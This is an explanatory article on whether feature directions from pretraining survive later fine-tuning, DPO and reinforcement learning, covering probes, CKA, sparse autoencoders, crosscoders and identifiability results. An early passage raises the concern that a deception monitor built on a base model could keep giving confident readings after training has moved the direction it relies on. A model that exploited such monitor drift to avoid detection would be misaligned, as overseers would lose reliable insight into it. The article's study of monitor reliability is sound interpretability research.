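# Stability and reuse of pretrained representations in later training

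## What does it mean to call pretrained features a coordinate system?

A language model is trained in several stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer, solve problems with checkable answers, or handle a new subject. Chat models are base models that have had this kind of later training.

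During pretraining, the network builds internal representations, which are patterns of numbers that track properties of the text such as its language or tone. Researchers disagree about what later training does to them. On one influential view, the coordinate-system picture, pretraining fixes a set of directions inside the network, like the axes of a map, and later training changes how the model uses those directions without moving them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, presents a related idea in popular form with the slogan that such learning is "a sculptor, not a source".

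Interpretability tools fitted to a base model carry over to models later trained from it only if the feature directions don't change. If later training mostly reuses existing features, developers could also inspect a base model to forecast what a given round of training is likely to bring out. The worry for alignment is that a monitor, such as one for deception, could keep producing confident readings after the direction it depends on has changed.

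### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that is hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up. It then passes through a series of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) works on each token separately. Both take their input from the stream by a linear projection and add their output back into it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

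After the last layer, the model compares the final activation h(x) for the text x with a vector u for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u_y) / Σ_v exp(h(x)·u_v)

Pretraining minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. The objective has no term for internal features, so they form only to the extent that they help with prediction.

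### What the later stages optimise

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, and the model learns to give those responses a higher probability.

Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In the older recipe, which *Value Drifts* (2025) sets out, developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to push the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give its loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

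−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability compared with the rejected one, where both probabilities are measured relative to the reference model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers rather than imitating a target text, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of those that pass. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer is rated relative to the rest of its group, as *WildTrace* (2026) explains. If every answer fails, they all get the same rating and the correctness reward provides no training signal. This is the mechanical basis of the sculptor slogan, but the slogan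 is only about the answers the model attempts. Training could make an occasional answer frequent and still rearrange a good deal inside the network.

Li and colleagues report that in post-training checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO spread activations over more dimensions, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards concentrates them in fewer. This finding does not settle whether pretrained features act as a coordinate system, because it concerns how many dimensions the activations fill and not which ones.

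### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the model represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from feature values to the activation has to be linear.

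Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations that average (4, 5) on French text and (1, 1) on English text. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction from English to French is (0.6, 0.8). The midpoint is (2.5, 3). A researcher can classify the language of a new text by subtracting the midpoint from its activation and projecting the result onto the direction. An activation of (4, 4) leaves (1.5, 1) and scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, on the French side. An activation of (2, 2) leaves (−0.5, −1) and scores −1.1, on the English side. A probe is a simple classifier of this sort, though an algorithm usually fits its direction to labelled examples. Steering uses the direction to change the activation instead of reading it. A researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and checks whether the output becomes French.

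It is not known how many features behave like this. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases is a seven-layer model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, so the board state was linearly readable when stones were labelled by owner instead of colour. Other features can't be represented by a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the theory to features that need several dimensions each. Some features in the coordinate system may therefore correspond to a plane instead of a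 single axis.

### More features than dimensions

A thousand-dimensional space can hold at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, whose number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. This interference is low when few features are active at once.

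Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. These were toy networks with artificial data, and the researchers are cautious about what carries over to real networks.

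When feature axes are not perpendicular, projecting an activation onto a feature's axis can give the wrong value for that feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. If "cat" is represented by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), a text about a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" vector gives 1.6 instead of 1, because "happy" adds 0.6. Reading "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, since that vector is perpendicular to "happy". Each reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those may lie at any angle to one another. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read them all linearly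 to a fixed accuracy.

A study that compares "the direction" of a feature before and after training therefore has to specify which of the two vectors it means. When features outnumber dimensions, they also do not form a coordinate system in the textbook sense, because many combinations of features add up to the same activation. Only the assumption that few features are active picks out one combination.

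### Four claims in one picture

The coordinate-system picture bundles together claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | Pretraining settles on a set of feature directions. | The directions keep turning until pretraining ends, or repeated fits on one model find no consistent direction. |
| Persistence | Later training leaves those directions in place. | The direction for a property after training lies at a wide angle to the earlier one, wider than refitting on an unchanged model would produce. |
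| Reuse | New behaviour works through those directions. | Removing the pretrained directions from the activations leaves the new behaviour intact. |
| Sufficiency | New behaviour needs nothing outside them. | Training that can only re-weight existing features stays below unrestricted training, or the behaviour depends on a feature the base model lacks. |

The claims can fail separately. The old directions might remain unchanged while a new behaviour uses new ones, so persistence would hold but reuse would fail. A behaviour might also rely mostly on old features but require one new feature, in which case only sufficiency would fail.

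The claim that pretraining forms a coordinate system applies to a single training run. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares separately pretrained models of equal width and finds that they arrange the same inputs in similar patterns, but their raw activations have almost nothing in common when compared direction by direction, so each run has its own axes. The claim therefore covers a base model and the models later trained from it, and differences between unrelated models are not evidence against it.

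If no new features form in later training, that is only weak evidence that the pretrained ones were sufficient. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a feature with zero strength at the start of later training stays at zero throughout, so no new features form, as the coordinate-system picture predicts. But if pretraining missed specialised features that the new data require, this model can lower its loss only by distorting the features it already has. The result may not hold in real networks, where a feature that starts out very weak, rather than at exactly zero, could still grow.

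### Three kinds of sameness

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) distinguishes three ways a feature can stay the same. Decodability means that a probe fitted to the current model can still read the property the feature represents. Direction stability means that the same direction still carries that property. One measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mechanistic stability means that the same computation in the network still produces and uses the feature.

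Nabi tested decodability and direction stability on Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it after GRPO. A probe could tell mathematics problems from factual questions essentially perfectly in both models, but the direction that separated them had an average cosine of only 0.45 between the two. Word counts alone separate the two kinds of question almost as well, so the property may be little more than vocabulary. The example still shows that a successful probe on the new model does not show whether the old direction survived.

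A moved direction also doesn't prove that the computation has changed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same, even though every cosine could drop. In practice the coordinates are less arbitrary than this argument implies. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Ordinary fine-tuning also starts from the existing weights, so there is no obvious reason it would rotate everything at once. A low cosine between a model and its descendant is therefore worth explaining, but it doesn't establish what happened to the mechanism.

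A stable, readable direction is not proof that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues stress that a network may hold readable information that its later layers ignore. To support a claim of reuse, a researcher has to intervene, by steering along the direction or deleting it, and check that the output changes accordingly.

### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Studies of weight matrices are often cited to support claims about features, and it is easy to confuse a matrix's singular vectors with feature directions. Any weight matrix W factors as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the link between each pair. These columns are the singular vectors, and they describe what the matrix would do to any input, while a feature direction describes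 where activations fall when the model processes actual text. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "spectral coordinate system" to refer to singular vectors.

Stable singular vectors do not guarantee stable features. If a matrix stretches its first axis by 4 and its second by 1, it maps a property represented along the input direction (1, 2) to the output direction (4, 2). If fine-tuning raises the second stretch factor from 1 to 3, the singular vectors stay the same, but the property's output direction becomes (4, 6), about 30 degrees from the old one. In a deep network, such shifts can add up across layers, with nonlinear steps in between. Conversely, singular vectors may turn within a part of the input space that real text hardly ever reaches, barely changing the activations.

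## How can we tell whether a representation has changed?

Researchers can check whether later training moved a feature by running the same texts through the model before and after that training and comparing the activations. They can use several measures for this comparison, and for the same pair of models one measure can stay at its maximum while another falls to zero. In the formulas below, h(x) is the activation for text x before later training, and h′(x) is the activation at the same layer and token afterwards.

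### Comparing activations and directions

The most direct measure is the cosine between the two activations for the same text, averaged over many texts:

average over x of h(x)·h′(x) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h′(x)‖)

Nabi subtracts this average cosine from 1 to get representation drift. The measure needs no labels, but it doesn't depend on the length of the activations, and it combines what all texts share with what distinguishes them. Suppose English texts have activations near (10, 1) and French texts near (10, −1), and training swaps the two. The feature that separates the languages has reversed, but the average cosine is still 0.98 because the large shared component hasn't changed. Conversely, adding the same vector to every activation can lower the cosine a good deal without changing the differences between texts.

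Direction stability follows a single property. For old and new directions v and v′, the cosine is

v·v′ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖)

In the swapped example, this cosine is −1. Nabi computes it in two ways, once from the difference between class averages and once from the weights of a probe. The difference between averages estimates the vector that represents the property, while the probe's weights estimate a vector used to read it, so the two cosines needn't agree. Neither cosine shows whether the property has become stronger or weaker. The probe cosine can also fall when only other features have moved, because a probe's weights are fitted to reduce interference from other features. Both estimates come from a finite sample of texts, so even two fits on an unchanged model would give a cosine somewhat below 1.

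Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of all the texts at once. Let each row of X be the activation for one text before training and each row of Y the activation for the same text afterwards, with the average of every column subtracted. The formula, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

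where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It has a simpler reading, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 when they are proportional.

Rotating all the activations preserves every dot product, so CKA doesn't change. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were matching layers of networks trained from different starting points, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary. They did not want a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear map, because such a measure gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are texts. Some of these maps also change what a network does, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel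 Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives batch normalisation as an example.

CKA's invariance to rotation is a drawback for testing the persistence claim, because the claim rules out rotations. CKA also depends mostly on the features that vary most. If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, uncorrelated one, deleting the lower-variance feature lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995.

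Probes provide two more measures. The first is the accuracy of the old probe, which classifies a new activation by the sign of w·h′(x) + b, using weights w and offset b fitted before the later training. This accuracy shows whether a monitor built on the base model would still work, but it can drop even if the direction hasn't changed. For instance, if training adds the same vector to every activation, all the texts may end up on one side of the old boundary. The second measure is the accuracy of a probe refitted to the new activations, which measures decodability regardless of where the direction now lies.

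### What a sparse autoencoder measures

All the measures that use labels require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, with the language model itself frozen, to split each activation into a few parts that people can interpret. In the standard form, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it, an encoder turns the activation h into a long list f of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

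f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of f is one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

so the SAE has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping S(f), a penalty on the active latents, low. In the older design, S(f) is the sum of the latents' values, known as an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a whole batch, so one token can use more latents than another. Researchers work out afterwards what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active.

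To compare a model before and after training, a researcher can train an SAE on the old activations and apply it to the new ones. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation that the SAE fails to rebuild:

average of ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / average of ‖h′ − mean of h′‖²

Like CKA, this figure depends mostly on the features with the most variance, so a small feature can vanish without changing it much. The figure can also rise because of a constant shift or a text format absent from the SAE's training data.

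The overlap of active latents measures how much a text activates the same parts of the dictionary before and after training. If A is the set of latents active on the text before training and B is the set active afterwards, the overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. With 64 latents active each time and 48 in common, the overlap is 48/80, or 0.6. A latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero, so a drop from 0.1 to 0 changes the overlap but a drop from 5 to 0.1 does not.

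### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations for two classes of text are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), plus a little noise, and later training rotates the whole space. A rotation of 63 degrees gives a cosine of 0.45 between the old and new directions, which matches the average direction stability that Nabi found in Qwen3-0.6B. The old SAE has two latents, one for each end of the horizontal axis. Ignoring the noise, the measures are as follows.

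| Measure | Rotation of 63° | Rotation of 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of matched activations | 0.45 | 0 |
| Direction stability | 0.45 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Old probe, accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Unexplained variance, old SAE | 79% | 100% |
| Overlap of active latents | 1 | about 0.5 |

At 63 degrees the classes lie at (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.45, −0.89). They are still on opposite sides of the old boundary, so the old probe still classifies every example correctly, even though the old axis now captures only 0.454² ≈ 0.21 of the variance. Each class still activates the same latent, but more weakly. At 90 degrees the activations have no component along the old axis except noise, so noise determines both the old probe's output and which latent is active.

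The old probe still works at 63 degrees only because the noise is small. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the rotation would lower the probe's accuracy from about 98% to about 82%, while a refitted probe would stay at 98%. The SAE result depends on the dictionary. Real dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and if this one also had latents along the vertical axis, it could reconstruct the rotated activations well using different latents. Low unexplained variance is therefore weak evidence that a representation has persisted, unless the same latents reconstruct the activations before and after the change.

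### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, study the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, which takes the activations of a base model and its chat version at the same layer. Each latent j has a single value f_j(x), computed from both activations, and two directions, d_base for rebuilding the base activation and d_chat for rebuilding the chat activation. If a feature is useful for only one model, the direction for the other should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by comparing the two lengths:

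Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A latent with Δ near 0.5 counts as shared, and one above 0.9 counts as chat-only. The chat-only latents may not all be features that chat training created.

Minder and colleagues show that the L1 penalty can make shared features look chat-only. For each latent, the penalty is f_j(x) × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), so it shortens both directions. Suppose a latent has the value 1, and the directions that best reconstruct the activations have length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of length, minimizing the sum of squared error and penalty shortens each direction by 0.2, or to zero if it is shorter than 0.2. The chat direction shrinks to 0.8 and the base direction to 0, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model has a weaker form of the feature. Minder and colleagues call this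 Complete Shrinkage.

Their other artefact, Latent Decoupling, arises because the crosscoder can describe one shared feature in two ways that have the same penalty. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same texts, each with one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2 and rebuild the activations just as well. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

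A test called Latent Scaling detects both artefacts. For a supposedly chat-only latent, it finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the part of the base activation that the crosscoder did not rebuild. It then divides this multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature is missing from the base model's error, and a high ratio suggests Complete Shrinkage. The same calculation on the part that the crosscoder did rebuild detects Latent Decoupling. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test.

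Training the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead corrects this. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks directions to zero, and it discourages splitting a shared feature in two because that would use two of the limited number of active latents. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues also checked the ranking by intervention. They added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. On the early tokens of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest Δ closed more of the gap.

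Even with this correction, a chat-only latent may not be a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different texts. Each latent has one value for both models, so it can't describe a feature that is active on different texts in the two models. This matters because only a new feature would count against the sufficiency claim.

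In *SAE on activation differences*, Jacob and Santiago subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's activation on the same text and train an SAE on the difference. This avoids sorting latents into shared and exclusive, a distinction they consider blurry. Steering with the resulting latents changed specific behaviours in Gemma 2 2B, such as role-play. They call these findings, from a two-week project, preliminary. Subtraction only makes sense if the two models have roughly the same axes. If training had rotated the whole space, every old feature would appear in the difference.

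### Is an SAE dictionary the coordinate system?

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, so even if pretraining fixes a set of feature directions, an SAE may not list them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from the same layer of Pythia 160M, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction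 was 30%.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automated check gave that description a high score. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

All of these figures come from comparisons of a model with itself. Suppose a researcher trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, and found that 42% of the latents matched. The researcher couldn't conclude that chat training had changed the model's representations without knowing how well two SAEs of the same model would match. Applying one dictionary to both models, or training a crosscoder, avoids the matching problem, although training could still have produced a different dictionary.

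The features an SAE finds depend on its size as well as its seed. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Adding latents like these to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so its original set of features was incomplete.

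Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that one latent can combine several features. To describe coloured shapes, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large one. This second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it shows that many latents are not basic units. The study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs.

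Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They also pair latents one to one, but they report the average cosine similarity over all pairs, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. The most frequently active latents averaged 0.96 and the rarest 0.51. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, the dictionary was half the size of the one Paulo and Belrose used for that model, and Song and colleagues chose their training settings for high consistency.

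They also present a theorem that any two SAE runs must find the same directions, up to order and scale, if the data is varied enough, each SAE rebuilds every activation exactly from k latents, and no activation has two different descriptions of that kind. Real SAEs always leave some variance unexplained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for language models. In an artificial dataset with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, so two runs can disagree even when both have found good directions.

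In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and around 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Deleting them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

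How stable the latents are depends on the type of SAE, but studies disagree about which type is best. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more repeatable, while Song and colleagues rank TopK highest, partly because their average includes the many rarely active latents of L1 SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Neither good reconstruction nor a plausible description of a latent is a substitute for measuring stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an SAE can function well without reproducible latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents became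 scarce, but automated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

Gerasimov and colleagues' most useful result for the coordinate-system picture is that the unstable latents together filled much the same subspace in every run, although individual ones rarely reappeared. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and the starting weights may determine which axes an SAE learns. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. Where it does apply, tracking single latents could suggest a change even though the plane had stayed in place, so it would be better to compare the planes.

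## Why does next-token prediction form reusable features, and when do they settle?

The pretraining loss rewards only good predictions, so any feature that helps with another task is a by-product. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) explains why we should expect such by-products to help with text classification. For example, ":)" is more likely than ":(" to follow a positive film review, so a model that predicts text well can already separate positive reviews from negative ones by the probabilities it gives these symbols. Neither symbol is very likely, because most continuations start a new sentence with a word like "The". Adding the prompt "This movie is" after the review helps, because it makes words such as "good" and "boring" probable.

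### Tasks that reduce to predicting the next word

Comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring" amounts to applying a linear classifier to the vector of next-word probabilities, with positive weights for some words, negative weights for others and zero for the rest. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a classifier solves it. Formally, let p*(x) be the vector of true next-word probabilities after the text x. A task is (τ, B)-natural if some weight vector v, with entries of at most B in absolute value, achieves a classification loss of at most τ using the score v·p*(x). B can be small when the words that distinguish the classes are probable, which is one reason prompts help.

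They prove that if a model's prediction loss is within ε of the lowest possible, a linear classifier on its probabilities can solve a natural task with a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the pretraining text covers the task's texts. If those texts make up a thousandth of the pretraining text, γ is 0.001. The bound is very loose because the proof must allow for the model making all its errors on those texts. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.14. With γ = 0.001, it is about 4.5. For comparison, under the standard hinge loss, a classifier that gives every text a score of zero has a loss of only 1. The formula shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a narrow task.

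The theorem also doesn't directly cover the features inside a model, because it concerns tens of thousands of output probabilities, while the final activation of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a different set of 768 numbers, the average of all the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities, provided that the task needs only information this average retains. To extend the bound to the activation, they assume that the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula is a quadratic function of the activation, which would make the average a linear function of the activation. On GPT-2, the quadratic fit was very good, but the linear relation was weak, leaving between 18% and 39% of the average's squared length unexplained on three sets of texts.

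They also trained linear classifiers on GPT-2 small without changing the model. The accuracies below are for sentences from film reviews and for news articles on four topics, without prompts.

| Input to the linear classifier | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Final activation | 87.5% | 90.7% |
| Probability-weighted average of token vectors | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Probabilities of about 30 relevant tokens | 82.6% | 83.8% |
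| Random projection of all probabilities to 768 numbers | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| Whole model fine-tuned, for comparison | 91.4% | 94.5% |

About 30 probabilities are enough to get most of the accuracy, which supports the idea that these tasks reduce to completing a sentence. The theorem holds for the average, but the activation does better, so the theory doesn't fully explain why pretrained features are useful. Fine-tuning adds another four points on each of the two tasks, so reusing the frozen final activation accounts for most of the performance but not all of it.

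### The loss does not choose the axes

A linear classifier can read sentiment from the activation whichever direction carries it, and the pretraining loss is just as indifferent. Write f(x) for the final activation and g(y) for the vector of token y (h(x) and u_y in the earlier formula), so that

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace every activation f(x) by Af(x) and every token vector g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The scores become

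(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y)

Every score stays the same, so the probabilities and the loss do too. For example, the activation (2, 1) and the token vector (1, 3) give a score of 5. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, the activation becomes (3, 1), the token vector becomes (1, 2), and the score is still 5. But two features that were perpendicular, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), are now 45 degrees apart, along (1, 0) and (1, 1).

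The loss therefore fixes neither the feature directions nor the angles between them, though a particular architecture may narrow the choice if it can't compute Af(x) for every A. Some measures for comparing models depend on this choice. Linear CKA is unaffected by a rotation but not by a shear like the one above, so two models with identical predictions can have a CKA below 1. A probe still gives the same readings on the new activations if its weights w are replaced with A⁻ᵀw.

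Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that under a mild condition this is all the freedom there is. Suppose two models of equal width assign the same probabilities to every token after every text, and let primes mark the second model. For any tokens a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The softmax sum cancels in the ratio, and taking logarithms gives

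(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

If activations have M dimensions, choose M pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations then combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

The same matrix links the two activations for every text, so the models match up to an invertible linear map. The diversity condition requires that M suitable pairs exist. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make it practically impossible for the condition to fail, and they count GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models it covers.

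Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition in *All or None*. If the token vectors don't differ along some direction, the activation's value in that direction doesn't affect the predictions, so a second model could replace it with anything, including a nonlinear function of the text. They prove that two models, even of different widths, make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their activations, and of their token vectors, that contribute to the scores. Certain linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can detect that a text is in English, therefore hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them, as long as the property lies in the part that affects the output.

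These theorems concern the final activation and token vectors, not the layers in between, and they require a shared vocabulary and exactly equal predictions, which real models never have. Marconato and colleagues note that a softmax gives every possible text some probability, so it can't match a source that never produces certain texts. There is some evidence that the conclusion holds approximately. Roeder and colleagues report that separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But even an exact match between two learned representations wouldn't show that either one recovers the true factors behind the data, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out.

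A researcher needs an assumption beyond the predictions to pick out particular axes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) considers models whose representations match, within some error, except for a rotation or reflection. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations vary independently, can then recover the same axes in both models, apart from their order and signs. SAEs rely on a different assumption, that few features are active at once.

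The axes a pretraining run ends with depend on its starting weights and the updates that followed, and later training begins from there. If those axes survive, it is probably because later training doesn't move the weights far enough to turn them. The loss doesn't push the axes back to their old positions once they have moved.

### Three phases of pretraining

To follow the overall shape of the activations through training, Li and colleagues fed text to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They took the last-layer activation of the final token in each text and computed its principal directions, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

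RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. The second measure, eigenspectrum decay, is how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Li and colleagues find that the variance along direction i is roughly proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth.

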